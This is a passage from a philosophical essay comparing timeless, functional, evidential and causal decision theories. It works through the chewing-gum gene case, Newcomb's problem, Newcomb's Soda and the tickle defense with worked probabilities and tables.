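Yudkowsky imagines a population in which people without the gene decide whether to chew gum by running a computation called E, which outputs "avoid". People with the gene run a different computation, X, which outputs "chew". Louie belongs to this population but doesn't know which computation he runs, so he doesn't know whether he has the gene.

The link between gum and the gene is now perfect. All the chewers have the gene, and 89% of them die. None of the others have it, and 11% of them die. This is as close as the death table can come to the 90% and 10% reported in the first study. (The earlier sums assumed a looser link, in which 90% of chewers had the gene.)

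For Louie, the diagram has six variables: whether he has the gene, which computation he runs, what E outputs, what X outputs, whether he chews, and whether he gets an abscess. The arrows are as follows:

- The gene has arrows to which computation Louie runs and to the abscess.
- Which computation he runs, the output of E and the output of X each have an arrow to whether he chews.
- Chewing has an arrow to the abscess.

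Yudkowsky's description omits the arrow from chewing to the abscess. He even writes that gum and abscesses are independent once we know about the gene, but in his own table chewing cuts a carrier's risk of death from 99% to 89%. The arrow has to be there, because without it Louie would have no medical reason to prefer either act.

The gene therefore determines what Louie will do, but not what either computation outputs. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two calculators arrives on your desk. One multiplies 678 by 987 and shows 669,186. The other multiplies 678 by 978 and shows 663,084. The coin determines which number you will see, but it doesn't affect either product. You can infer how the coin landed from seeing 669,186 on the screen, but not from a mathematician telling you that 678 × 987 is 669,186.

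Louie can hold all of these beliefs together:

- Anyone in this population who chews has the gene and will probably die of an abscess.
- If X outputs "chew", fewer carriers die than if X outputs "avoid".
- The outputs of E and X do not affect the chance that Louie has the gene.

Yudkowsky's argument depends on the last belief. With that belief, Louie can regard a chewing stranger as a probable carrier and still treat the gene's probability as fixed when he considers what X should output.

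### What X should output

Let half the population have the gene, and leave E's output at "avoid". If X outputs "chew", the carriers chew and everyone else avoids gum. If X outputs "avoid", nobody chews. The average chance of death is

X outputs "chew": 0.5 × 89% + 0.5 × 11% = 50%

X outputs "avoid": 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 11% = 55%

So X should output "chew" regardless of the base rate. If a fraction *g* of the population has the gene, the output "chew" lowers the average risk by 10*g* percentage points, which is positive as long as there are any carriers.

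A plain evidential reasoner conditions on what Louie does. If Louie chews, he must be running X, so he has the gene and his chance of dying is 89%. If he avoids gum, he must be running E and his chance of dying is only 11%, so the evidential reasoner avoids gum.

The 11% figure assumes that Louie is sure X outputs "chew". If he is only 90% sure, some of the people who avoid gum could be carriers, and the chance of death given that he avoids gum rises to 19%. That chance cannot exceed 55%, the rate if nobody chews, so avoiding gum is still much better news than chewing.

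Louie should chew under both CDT and TDT, but the numbers differ slightly. Intervening on Louie's act means supposing that he chews whether or not he has the gene, which gives the 48.5% we calculated earlier. Supposing that X outputs "chew" means supposing that he chews only if he has the gene. If he doesn't have it, he runs E and misses the small benefit of gum, which cuts a non-carrier's risk from 11% to 8%. Half of that three-point reduction accounts for the difference between CDT's 48.5% and TDT's 50%.

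We can ask the same question about E. With half the population carrying the gene, the average chance of death for each pair of outputs is

| | X outputs "chew" | X outputs "avoid" |
|---|---|---|
| E outputs "chew" | 48.5% | 53.5% |
| E outputs "avoid" | 50% | 55% |

E should output "chew" as well, whatever X does. For a general base rate *g*, the right output from X is worth 10*g* points and the right output from E is worth 3(1 − *g*). Their sum is 3 + 7*g*, the same medical benefit that chewing has under CDT, but under TDT it is split between the two computations.

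But E outputs "avoid", so it can't be applying TDT correctly. If everyone followed TDT, E and X would both output "chew", and the correlation would vanish, as it did among the causal reasoners. The correlation persists in Yudkowsky's story only because people without the gene decide badly.

### The contested step

"Louie chews" combines two pieces of information, that X outputs "chew" and that Louie runs X. Louie starts with a 50% probability of having the gene. Learning only that X outputs "chew" leaves it at 50%, but then learning that he runs X raises it to 100%. Under TDT, he supposes only that X has a certain output, not that he runs X, so his probability of having the gene stays at 50%.

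In symbols, with *g* running over "gene present" and "gene absent", the timeless calculation is

P(abscess | X = chew) = Σ P(*g* | X = chew) · P(abscess | *g*, X = chew)

and the evidential calculation is

P(abscess | Louie chews) = Σ P(*g* | Louie chews) · P(abscess | *g*, Louie chews)

The timeless sum uses P(gene | X = chew) = 0.5, which is the base rate, while the evidential sum uses P(gene | Louie chews) = 1. The critics of TDT object to its use of 0.5.

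The timeless sum uses ordinary conditioning, but it doesn't change the probability of the gene. In a causal diagram, two causes of the same event can be independent until you learn that the event happened. For example, a car may fail to start because the battery is dead or because the tank is empty. Learning that the tank is empty doesn't change the probability that the battery is dead. But if you already know that the car won't start, finding petrol in the tank makes a dead battery more likely. Similarly, the output of X and the identity of Louie's computation both affect whether he chews, and they are independent until somebody conditions on his chewing.

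No arrow leads into the output of X, so conditioning on it gives the same result as intervening on it, as in Andy's case. Someone who hopes to replace the "do" in FDT with ordinary conditioning can therefore still get this answer, as long as they keep the diagram.

Other statements of the theory would exclude the gene even if the diagram had an arrow from the gene to the output. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky writes that TDT "does not update any physical or logical parent of the logical output". A reasoner who followed this rule would cut the arrow. The last step of Altair's procedure would also cut it, because that step removes every arrow into the decision node. A critic who wants Louie to learn about his genes from his choice therefore has to reject the rule about cutting as well as the diagram.

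Altair's own medical example involves *Toxoplasma gondii*, a parasite that makes infected rats less afraid of cats. He supposes that it also makes people adore cats. Let *B* be the harm from the symptoms and *s* the small pleasure of adoring cats. A follower of EDT adores cats only if

*s*/*B* > P(symptoms | adore cats) − P(symptoms | don't)

If the difference on the right is five percentage points, the pleasure must be worth more than a twentieth of the harm. A follower of CDT adores cats for any positive *s*. Altair doesn't apply TDT to this case, but the result is easy to work out. The parasite does not run or predict the agent's decision process, so the computation node has no arrow to the infection. The infection keeps its original probability, so the TDT agent adores cats.

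### Where to make the cut

Supposing an output is one of several ways to reason from a point above Louie's act in the diagram. *Decision theory*, a post comparing ways an agent can use Pearl's diagrams, describes an agent that imagines setting its own "innards" by hand. This agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem because the Predictor scanned the innards that produce the choice. We can apply this to Louie by treating which computation he runs as his innards. In the table below, half the population has the gene, E outputs "avoid", and X outputs "chew" except where Louie supposes otherwise.

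| What Louie supposes | Chance of the gene in each case | Chance of death in each case |
|---|---|---|
| He learns that he chews / avoids gum | 100% / 0% | 89% / 11% |
| He learns that he runs X / E | 100% / 0% | 89% / 11% |
| An intervention makes him run X / E | 50% / 50% | 48.5% / 55% |
| An intervention makes him chew / avoid gum | 50% / 50% | 48.5% / 55% |
| X outputs "chew" / "avoid" | 50% / 50% | 50% / 55% |

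Louie decides against chewing gum only in the two rows where he revises his probability for the gene. If he intervenes on which computation he runs, he cuts the arrow from the gene and decides to chew. An agent that intervenes on its own computation therefore takes one box and chews the gum, as TDT is meant to do.

Any intervention downstream of the gene and upstream of both the act and the prediction therefore gives that pair, whether or not it uses a computation node. We need computation nodes when we already know the agent's complete physical state and are unsure only what it will do, as with Andy and his copy.

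All three interventions in the table have a drawback. Once Louie sees himself chewing, he should conclude that he runs X and has an 89% chance of dying, and a life insurer who saw him chewing would conclude the same. The 50% in the last row is therefore not a forecast of what will happen to him if he chews.

In *Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky says that CDT gives the right answer about smoking but that "the internal calculation performed is wrong", because smokers do not have the base-rate chance of cancer. Louie's timeless calculation has the same fault.

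Yudkowsky avoids the fault in that article with a version of the tickle defense, in which the agent conditions on the starting state of its computation, including any desire to smoke. If Louie likewise knew that he runs X, he would have as much information as a genetic test would give him. He would still chew, and his forecasts would be accurate. Yudkowsky adds that an agent who can't observe its own utility function is taking "a step outside the timeless decision theory as formulated". Louie seems to be in a similar position, since he can't tell which computation he runs.

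If Louie works through the argument for chewing and acts on it, he can't be running E, because E outputs "avoid". He can then infer that he runs X and has the gene. This doesn't change his decision, but he can no longer give the gene a probability of 50%.

### What would keep the gene in

TDT tells an agent to suppose an output for "this computation", and Louie could understand those words in two ways. If he runs X, he could take them as a name for X, as "678 × 987" names one particular product. He would then ask what would happen if X had a different output, and the probability that he has the gene would stay the same. If he runs E, the words name E, and the better output is again "chew". On this reading, he doesn't need to know which computation is his.

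Louie could also take "this computation" as a description, meaning "whichever computation I run". Its output then does depend on the gene, because the gene determines which computation he runs. He knows that E outputs "avoid", so if he conditions on his computation outputting "chew", he must conclude that he runs X and has the gene. His chances of death are then 89% if he chews and 11% if he doesn't, just as under EDT.

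Yudkowsky's phrase "the abstract computation you implement", from *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, fits either reading, but his diagram requires the first. It has separate nodes for E and X, and no node for the output of whichever one Louie runs. If someone added that node and treated it as the decision node, the gene would be one of its ancestors. Conditioning on the node would then change the gene's probability, and only an intervention would leave that probability unchanged.

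Another assumption in the diagram is that a gene can determine which computation a person runs, among computations that reach different decisions from the same medical facts. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues that it would be absurd for a lesion to cause smoking by leading people to follow a decision rule. If a lesion affects people's desires and beliefs, it will make them smoke whether or not they know about it. EDT and CDT rarely disagree except in problems like this one, so a lesion that made people follow CDT would affect smoking mainly among people who had read the study. Such a lesion could hardly explain the correlation the study found.

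The objection makes Yudkowsky's story less believable, but he doesn't need that story to keep the correlation. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that an agent's decision procedure may not always control what the agent does. If it controls the act with probability *p*, and smoking is worth $1,000, the output "smoke" is worth *p* × $1,000 more than the output "refrain". The lesion can influence behavior in the remaining cases, so smokers can still have the lesion more often than other people, even if everyone runs the same procedure.

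For example, suppose that everyone who has read the gum studies runs the same computation, which controls what they do 20% of the time. The rest of the time, carriers chew out of habit and non-carriers don't. If the computation outputs "chew", all the carriers chew and so do a fifth of the non-carriers. About 83% of chewers then have the gene, and 75.5% of chewers die, compared with 11% of people who avoid gum. So gum is still bad news about a person's genes. The average chance of death over the whole population is

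output "chew": 0.5 × 89% + 0.5 × (0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 11%) = 49.7%

output "avoid": 0.5 × (0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 89%) + 0.5 × 11% = 51%

The output "chew" is better by 1.3 percentage points, a fifth of the 6.5-point benefit under CDT. Here the gene doesn't determine which computation anyone runs. It affects behavior only when the computation is not in control, so it has no arrow into the output and drops out of the calculation.

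A follower of TDT would take the gene into account if an arrow ran the other way, from the computation's output to the gene. Inheritance could create such an arrow. If earlier generations had faced the same question and run X, the output "chew" would have let 11% of carriers reach 50 instead of 1%, and more of them might have passed on the gene. Louie can ignore this possibility if nobody in those generations had read the studies.

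In a clearer case, a doctor perfectly predicts what each patient's computation will output and implants the gene before birth in those who will chew. Both the gene and the chewing then depend on that output. If Louie's computation outputs "chew", he has the gene and an 89% chance of dying. If it outputs "avoid", he doesn't have the gene and his chance is 11%. He should avoid gum, for the same reason that Andy takes one box. *chocolate ice cream after all* argues that one-boxers should treat an inherited gene the same way if their choices reveal it reliably enough, but in Yudkowsky's diagram the gene depends on the output only because the doctor predicts it.

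## The arguments for letting only the computation count

Yudkowsky's diagram leaves the gene out, but a critic could draw a different diagram or make the decision without one. So Yudkowsky has to explain why an agent should consider the evidence its choice gives about a prediction but ignore the evidence it gives about a gene. His first argument is about what an agent would commit to doing if it could decide in advance.

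### Resolving in advance

Suppose you can make a resolution that you are certain to carry out, and you make it before the Predictor studies you. Resolving to take only box B causes the Predictor to put a million dollars in it, so followers of CDT and EDT should both make that resolution. Yudkowsky observes that a follower of CDT has no such reason to resolve to avoid gum, because avoiding it would give up the protection gum provides and have no effect on the gene. He concludes that the two problems differ in structure, contrary to what Gibbard and Harper said.

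This need not be a problem for a follower of EDT. People have their genes from conception, so an early resolution to avoid gum is good news about their genes, just as a late decision is. To make EDT's early and late recommendations conflict, Yudkowsky needed a hidden cause that takes effect only after the resolution, as in his example, Newcomb's Soda.

You are about to take part in a study in which an algorithm will give you one of two sodas, with equal chances, and you won't know which. The Chocolate Soda creates a strong desire for chocolate ice cream, and the Vanilla Soda creates one for vanilla. You can't detect the desire by introspection, only by seeing which ice cream you pick. After the study, everyone who drank the Chocolate Soda receives $1,000,000, and everyone who ate vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. Of the earlier subjects who ate chocolate ice cream, 90% had drunk the Chocolate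 Soda, and of those who ate vanilla, 90% had drunk the Vanilla Soda.

Once you have drunk the soda, the expected winnings under EDT are

chocolate: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000

vanilla: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000

But a resolution you make before drinking is no evidence about what the algorithm will do later, so at that point the sums are

resolve on chocolate: 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000

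resolve on vanilla: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $501,000

A follower of EDT who foresees that she will pick chocolate should therefore pay up to $1,000 for a device that forces her to eat vanilla. After drinking the soda, she would pay up to $799,000 to escape from it. The three theories compare as follows:

| | Newcomb's problem: in advance / at the time | Newcomb's Soda: in advance / at the time |
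|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box / one box | vanilla / chocolate |
| CDT | one box / both boxes | vanilla / vanilla |
| TDT | one box / one box | vanilla / vanilla |

Only a follower of TDT makes the same choice at both times in both problems.

Yudkowsky tried the two problems on four friends who had not heard of Newcomb's problem, telling them that the Predictor was right 90% of the time. One took both boxes and vanilla. The other three took one box and vanilla, though one of them had first said chocolate. The sample is small, as he admits, but the answers count against Nozick's suggestion that people weigh the two kinds of expected utility. In both problems, the evidential sums differ by $799,000 and the causal sums differ by $1,000 in the opposite direction. Someone should therefore take one box and chocolate if they give the evidential sum more than 1/800 of the weight, and both boxes and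 vanilla if they give it less, so no fixed weighting leads to one box and vanilla.

### The case for chocolate

A blogger writing as pallas defends chocolate in *chocolate ice cream after all*. Let *p* be the probability that a subject picks the flavor that matches her soda. Chocolate is then better news than vanilla if

*p* × $1,000,000 > (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

which holds when *p* is above 50.05%, the same break-even point as in Newcomb's problem. At *p* = 50% the sodas have no effect, and a follower of EDT takes vanilla and expects $501,000, like everyone else. To show what happens at the other extreme, pallas sets *p* at 99.9999% and imagines playing a million times. By this count, always picking chocolate wins $999,999,000,000 and always picking vanilla wins $1,001,000,000, about 999 times less.

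The second figure can't be right for a player who always picks vanilla, whichever soda she has drunk. The algorithm would give her the Chocolate Soda in about half of the million rounds, so she would win about $501,000,000,000. pallas gets the much smaller sum by assuming that she drinks the Chocolate Soda only once. That would be correct for a million vanilla choices collected from ordinary subjects, nearly all of whom picked vanilla because they had drunk the Vanilla Soda. A player who always picks chocolate also gets the Chocolate Soda only half the time and wins about $500,000,000,000, a billion dollars less than the player who always picks vanilla.

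A commenter on the post puts the objection in terms of groups. If all followers of EDT pick chocolate, half of them will have drunk each soda, so within that group the choice isn't evidence of having won the million. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, if all followers of EDT take one box, the Predictor foresees it and they all get the money.

In the discussion, pallas answers that the sodas might affect which arguments people find convincing, so that those who drank the Chocolate Soda are drawn to EDT and the rest to CDT. This is coherent, and being persuaded to eat chocolate would then be real evidence of the million. But it doesn't help with resolutions, because you make those before you drink anything, when no soda can have influenced your opinions.

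On resolutions, pallas has a separate reply. If only you can bind yourself, EDT does favor resolving to eat vanilla, but you are then playing a different game from the earlier subjects. If every subject makes a binding resolution and the 90% figure still holds, resolving to eat vanilla is evidence that you will get the Vanilla Soda. A follower of EDT would then favor chocolate both before and after drinking, so there would be no inconsistency.

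A random draw can't match 90% of the resolutions people have already made, except by luck. If the resolutions bind people, the sodas can't produce the match by changing what they eat either. So either some resolutions fail, or the algorithm takes them into account when it hands out the sodas. If some fail, resolving on vanilla is still no evidence about the draw. If the algorithm takes them into account, it plays the same role as the Predictor, and a follower of TDT would resolve on chocolate too.

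So EDT favors one choice before the soda and another after it. A follower of EDT can say that her reasons have changed, because deciding on vanilla after the soda is bad news and deciding on it beforehand is not. A follower of CDT can say something similar about Newcomb's problem, where an early resolution causes the Predictor to fill the box and a late decision does not. Yudkowsky rejects both defenses because he holds that a change of mind is a fault if people who choose the same act get the same outcome no matter when they decide on it.

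But he tests for the same outcome differently in the two problems. In Newcomb's problem, he compares different people, and those who resolved in advance to take one box leave with as much money as those who chose it on the spot. If we compare different people in Newcomb's Soda, timing does matter, because people who resolved to eat vanilla average $501,000, while earlier subjects who ate it averaged $101,000. The outcomes are the same only if we compare a person with herself and hold fixed the soda she drank. If we held the contents of box B fixed in Newcomb's problem, taking one box would cost $1,000 whenever you decided to do it. We need a reason to hold the soda fixed but let the contents of the box vary, and the restriction was supposed to provide it.

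The argument still shows that followers of EDT will pay to commit themselves in advance in Newcomb's Soda. It shows less about the gene cases, since nobody can make a resolution before being conceived.

### One calculation with two outputs

Yudkowsky's second argument is his charge that Bob was inconsistent to imagine one calculation giving different outputs in two places. Avoiding that inconsistency is a good reason to let the computation's output count, but to justify the restriction we also need a reason to let nothing else count.

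An evidentialist may say that a follower of TDT makes the same mistake about genes. In Louie's population, all carriers chew gum and nobody else does. When Louie supposes that X outputs "avoid", he imagines carriers who avoid gum, but there are none.

The two cases differ, though, because Bob changes the output in one place but not in another, while Louie changes what X outputs everywhere, so all the carriers in his imagined world behave alike. All carriers do chew, but only because X outputs "chew", so he has no reason to keep that fact fixed while supposing that X outputs something else. His supposition may be impossible, as 678 × 987 = 669,168 is, but it doesn't have two calculators showing different answers to the same multiplication.

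The evidentialist has a stronger case when the link between soda and choice is stipulated to be perfect. pallas considers a version of Newcomb's Soda in which *p* is exactly 1, so everyone who eats vanilla gets $1,000 and everyone who eats chocolate gets $1 million. But a player who would eat vanilla whichever soda she drank can't exist in this game if the random draw might give her the Chocolate Soda. To keep the link perfect, we have to give up either the random draw or her ability to stick to vanilla. Another commenter gives up the second, suggesting that someone who resolved on a flavor and then drank the wrong soda would find herself abandoning the resolution. It is then unclear how advice about choosing could help her.

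A bigger problem for the consistency argument is that most predictions don't come from running a copy of anyone. A Predictor who is right 90% of the time makes mistakes, so a one-boxer could find the box empty without contradiction. Yudkowsky retells a more natural case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are stranded in the desert, and a selfish driver will take you home if he expects you to pay him $100 afterwards. The trip costs him $20. You are a poor liar, so he can tell from your face whether you mean to pay. Paying does you no good once you are home, so a follower of CDT who foresees this won't mean to pay and gets left in the desert.

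Yudkowsky likes to imagine that the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who spent decades studying facial expressions. He thinks your choice should count as evidence about the driver's opinion even if your face reveals only a little about what you will do. But your expression isn't a second run of your decision, so you can imagine looking honest in the desert and refusing to pay at home without imagining one calculation with two outputs. People have no doubt done this. If consistency were the only reason to let a choice count as evidence, your choice would not count as evidence about the driver's opinion or about the gene.

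Yudkowsky can fall back on the first argument here. Resolving to pay would change your face, and no resolution would change your genes.

### Trying the other act just once

Someone who has always done one thing might try to settle the matter by experiment, doing the other just once to see what happens.

Yudkowsky describes a series of Newcomb problems in which the Predictor is right 90% of the time about each choice, whatever the person did in earlier rounds. Someone who takes one box in the first five rounds and both boxes in the sixth still has a 90% chance of finding box B empty in the sixth.

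Suppose that on any given day, carriers of the gum gene chew gum with probability 90% and other people with probability 10%, and that each day's choice is independent of the others once we know whether the person has the gene. Someone who starts with an even chance of having it avoids gum for five days and chews on the sixth. Each day without gum divides the odds that she has the gene by nine, and the day with gum multiplies them by nine. The odds end up at 1 to 6,561, or about 0.015%. She would be wrong to expect the one piece of gum to raise the probability to 90%, as she might from the figures for chewers in general.

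A single departure from habit goes with an empty box but not with a bad gene. This is weaker support for TDT than it seems, because a follower of EDT who uses all her evidence, including her own past behavior, would have calculated the same 0.015%. The two experiments turn out differently because a person has one set of genes for life, while the Predictor makes a new forecast each round. If subjects drank a new soda each round, the soda could change from round to round as the forecast does, and an ordinary subject who ate vanilla five times and then chocolate would probably have just drunk the Chocolate Soda. Yet a follower of TDT ignores the soda, just as she ignores the gene.

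A planned experiment doesn't favor TDT over EDT either. Suppose you decide, before drinking, to eat chocolate ice cream in the next round to see whether it brings you the million. You will get the million half the time. A follower of TDT expects this, but so does a follower of EDT, because she knows she made the plan before the algorithm chose her soda. If you get the idea after drinking, the soda may have caused it, and picking chocolate is then evidence that you will get the million. A follower of TDT who sees what she has picked should draw this conclusion too, just as Louie should conclude that he has the gene once he sees himself chewing.

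Flipping a coin to choose the ice cream would rule out any influence from the soda. But if a coin decides whether people take one box or both, and the Predictor can't foresee how it will land, box B will be full equally often for both groups, so testing by coin favors two-boxing.

Followers of EDT and TDT who agree on the facts will forecast the same result for any such experiment. They disagree about whether to *decide* by the probability they would have after seeing themselves act, and no experiment can settle that disagreement.

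### Better off than whom?

Elga's *Newcomb University* (2020) turns the one-boxers' argument from wealth into a short play. Professor Causey, a causal decision theorist, works in a building where the electrical outlets scan the brain of anyone who comes near. If an outlet predicts that you will touch it, it gives you a shock when you do, or a slightly worse one if you don't. If it predicts that you won't touch it, it never shocks you, and it plays a nice melody if you touch it after all, though nobody has ever heard this happen. Touching is better whatever the outlet predicted, so Causey puts his finger in every outlet he passes and gets a shock every time, while the children and first-year students walk by unharmed.

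Causey is worse off than the students, but better off than if he had held back after the outlet predicted a touch. Elga mentions a reply along these lines on behalf of CDT. Someone like Causey can usually choose only between shocks, so he need not be embarrassed about choosing the milder one.

Defenders of TDT side with the students here. But they can't defend that position just by counting who gets hurt, because people who avoid gum also do much better than people who chew it, and in Newcomb's Soda the people who eat chocolate end up richer.

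In the second scene, Professor Evidentia wants her visitor, Ms. Neutra, to get as few shocks as possible, and this is why she is aiming a stun gun at her. A week ago, a device predicted whether Evidentia would fire. If it predicted that she wouldn't, it gave Neutra twenty shocks that week. So if Evidentia fires, Neutra will almost certainly have had one shock in total, and if she doesn't, twenty. Neutra remembers what happened last week and begs her not to fire, but Evidentia covers her own ears when Neutra tries to tell her. If Evidentia knew, she would see no point in firing, and the device would have predicted that and given Neutra the twenty shocks.

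Neutra thinks both professors are irrational. Elga disagrees because the two situations have the same structure. He suspects that the details of at least one of the stories mislead us. For instance, we may find it hard to believe that the outlets aren't ordinary. He thinks anyone who defends CDT or EDT should also explain why the opposite answer is so tempting.

TDT doesn't satisfy Neutra either. Both devices predict a decision, so a follower of TDT leaves the outlets alone and fires the stun gun. A follower of FDT might not even need to block her ears. If the device had forecast what she would do on hearing that Neutra had received no shocks, she could hear this news and still fire, just as Fiona leaves the thousand dollars when she can see the million. If giving up gum counts against EDT, it is hard to see why these choices shouldn't count against TDT and FDT.

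Followers of CDT, like followers of EDT, can do better by avoiding information. Yudkowsky describes a Predictor who never errs, but who in 10% of cases waits until you have chosen and then fills box B if you took it alone. A follower of CDT who doesn't know which case she is in takes one box, because there is a 10% chance that this will cause the million to appear. She gets $1,000,000. If she is told which case it is, she takes both boxes in the other 90% of cases, and her expected winnings drop to 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,900. She should therefore pay up to $899,100 not to find out. A follower of TDT takes one box in either case, so she loses nothing by finding out.

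### Fair problems and fair experiments

Yudkowsky agrees that being worse off doesn't always mean you chose badly. Suppose a superintelligence rewards people for picking whichever box comes first alphabetically without thinking about the consequences. People who think about the consequences will lose, but that doesn't show that thinking about them is a bad way to choose. He counts losses against a decision theory only in "decision-determined" problems, where the only fact about you that affects what happens to you is what sort of choice you make.

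Past results are not enough to show that a problem is of this kind. In one of his examples, everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week and everyone who took vaccine B was ill for a month. But B causes a month of illness only in people with one genotype. It causes one day of illness in people with another genotype, none of whom, by chance, had taken it. Someone who knows all this and has the second genotype should take B, despite the past results.

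By this standard, Newcomb's problem is fair and the gum studies are not. We can work out what is in box B from the sort of choice you make alone, but to work out your chance of an abscess we also need to know whether you have the gene. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with Rachel, a two-boxer invented by the philosopher James Joyce. Rachel wishes she were more like Irene, who takes one box, but says she envies Irene's options, not her choice. Yudkowsky replies that the only thing Rachel needs to have in common with Irene is taking one box. By contrast, a carrier who envies people without the gene would gain nothing by becoming someone who avoids gum.

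This explains why defenders of TDT treat the two records differently, but it won't persuade people who start from another theory. Yudkowsky himself describes a narrower class of problems, where your outcome depends only on acts you have already performed. Followers of CDT do as well as anyone on those problems, which don't include Newcomb's. A follower of EDT could say that the fair measure is how well people do, on average, when they perform a given act, and by that measure she would do best by definition.

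*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) treats the dispute as a disagreement about how to design a thought experiment, whose results follow from the description of the problem. An experimenter could vary people's acts and hold fixed everything the acts don't cause. Or she could vary the decision theories people use and let the Predictor respond to them. An evidentialist would prefer to compare people who perform different acts, without controlling for the prediction. Greene discusses Newcomb's problem, but we can extend the comparison to the other two cases using the figures already given.

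| What we compare | Newcomb's problem (one box / both) | Chewing gum (chew / avoid) | Newcomb's Soda (chocolate / vanilla) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts, with all else held fixed | both boxes win by $1,000 | 48.5% / 55% die | $500,000 / $501,000 |
| Decision theories, assigned at random | $990,000 / $11,000 | 48.5% / 55% die | $500,000 / $501,000 |
| People who happen to perform each act | $990,000 / $11,000 | 80.9% / 19.8% die | $900,000 / $101,000 |

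The second row matches the choices of a follower of TDT in all three cases. Greene argues for this kind of comparison, partly because followers of EDT, who get rich by one-boxing in the standard Newcomb's problem, end up poor in the version with transparent boxes. He also sees a difficulty in the evidentialist's design, which favors avoiding the harmless act in medical cases unless some version of the tickle defense works.

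The second row rests on a real difference between genes and predictions. If the experimenter assigns people their decision theories before the Predictor studies them, the forecasts will change to match, but people's genes will stay the same however early she does it. A two-boxer can object that in Newcomb's problem the Predictor has already made its prediction, so a theory assigned now would not change what is in the box. But a one-boxer who accepts the second row has a principled reason to chew gum.

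An evidentialist will object to the random assignment. Suppose the gene influences which theory people believe, so that 90% of those whose theory favors chewing are carriers, compared with 10% of the others. If we compare people by the theories they actually hold, 80.9% of the first group die and 19.8% of the second, as in the bottom row. Chewers have the lower death rate in the experiment because random assignment removes the correlation between the gene and the theory, but that correlation remains for a person deciding whether to chew.

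## Whether self-knowledge already removes the evidence about the gene

Someone deciding whether to chew gum may be able to remove the evidential link between the gene and her choice through introspection. If she already knows everything about her own mind that the gene could have affected, her choice is no further evidence about the gene, and chewing is permissible under EDT. Medical cases would then be no reason to adopt TDT's restriction.

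### Noticing the urge

Defenders of EDT start by asking how the gene gets people to chew. The most plausible answer is that it gives them an urge, and people can usually tell when they have an urge. Suppose the gene affects chewing in no other way. The urge comes to 98% of carriers and 2% of everyone else. Eleven in twelve of the people who feel it chew gum, and so does one in twelve of those who don't. Among 1,200 people, half of them carriers, the numbers are

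| | Carriers | Non-carriers | Share with the gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urge, chews | 539 | 11 | 98% |
| Urge, avoids gum | 49 | 1 | 98% |
| No urge, chews | 1 | 49 | 2% |
| No urge, avoids gum | 11 | 539 | 2% |

Altogether, 540 of the 600 chewers have the gene, and so do 60 of the 600 people who avoid gum. These are the same 90% and 10% that led followers of EDT to give up gum. But among people who feel the urge,

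P(gene | urge, chew) = 539/550 = 0.98

P(gene | urge, avoid) = 49/50 = 0.98

Someone who feels the urge has already had her bad news, and refusing gum won't take it back. Under EDT, her chance of dying is

chew: 0.98 × 89% + 0.02 × 8% = 87.4%

avoid: 0.98 × 99% + 0.02 × 11% = 97.2%

so she chews. Someone without the urge compares 9.6% with 12.8% and chews too.

This is the tickle defense, named after a thought experiment about Newcomb's problem that is retold in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023). You feel a tickle in your left little finger if and only if the Predictor has put the million in the box. Once you have checked for the tickle, your choice gives you no further evidence about the box, so you take both boxes even if you follow EDT.

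The urge doesn't have to screen off the gene completely for EDT to favor chewing. If a person who avoids gum would have a 50% chance of carrying the gene, EDT still favors chewing as long as that chance would be below 58% if she chewed. In Newcomb's problem, a much smaller difference in probability is enough to change what EDT favors. By Khan's formula, EDT favors one-boxing whenever the probability of the million is more than a tenth of a percentage point ($1,000/$1,000,000) higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing.

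Nobody feels a tickle in the usual version of Newcomb's problem, so a follower of EDT who notices her urges will chew gum and take one box. These are the choices TDT recommends, and she needs no restriction to reach them. But they depend on what she can feel, since she would give up gum if she noticed less and might take both boxes if she noticed more.

### Reconsidering a tentative decision

The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a rational person always has something as good as a tickle. As Huttegger explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023), Eells assumed that a hidden cause can affect a rational person's choice only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best. A full description of those beliefs and desires is called a "metatickle". Write *T* for the metatickle, *C* for the hidden cause and *A* for the act. If *C* works only through *T*,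 then

P(*A* | *T*, *C*) = P(*A* | *T*, not *C*)

If she knows *T* for certain, we don't need to condition on it, so the act is equally likely with or without the cause. Independence is symmetric, so the cause is equally likely whether or not she performs the act.

Eells later described how an agent might come to know her metatickle, a procedure Sobel (1986) summarizes in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*. The agent works out which act is best by EDT and leans toward it. She then treats that leaning as evidence, works out the best act again, and repeats this until nothing changes.

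Suppose that leaning toward an act is as good a sign of the gene as performing it, and that the act adds nothing once she knows her leaning. On the first pass she compares 80.9% with 19.8% and leans toward avoiding gum. This lowers her probability of having the gene to 10%, whatever she goes on to do. On the second pass she compares

chew: 0.1 × 89% + 0.9 × 8% = 16.1%

avoid: 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 11% = 19.8%

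and leans toward chewing. That may push the probability of the gene back up to 90%, but chewing still wins, by 80.9% to 90.2%, and she has nothing left to reconsider.

The same procedure leads to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Someone who first leans toward taking one box becomes 99% sure that it is full. Taking both is then worth $991,000 and taking one is worth $990,000, so she switches. Now she is 99% sure that the box is empty, but taking both is still worth $1,000 more, so she does that and will probably leave with $1,000.

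The second version of the defense gets the gum case right, but Yudkowsky complains that it gives up the million in Newcomb's problem, which made EDT attractive. Eells wouldn't have minded, since he wanted EDT to agree with CDT. But the second version can't replace TDT for anyone who wants to both take one box and chew gum.

### Does the evidence really disappear?

Brian Skyrms built a model of deliberation in which Eells's procedure gets stuck. Let *x* be the probability a person assigns to taking both boxes. As she deliberates, *x* rises whenever two-boxing has the higher expected utility under EDT and falls whenever one-boxing does. Skyrms also assumed that the evidential gap, P(full | one box) − P(full | both boxes), is wide while she is undecided and closes smoothly as she becomes sure of either act.

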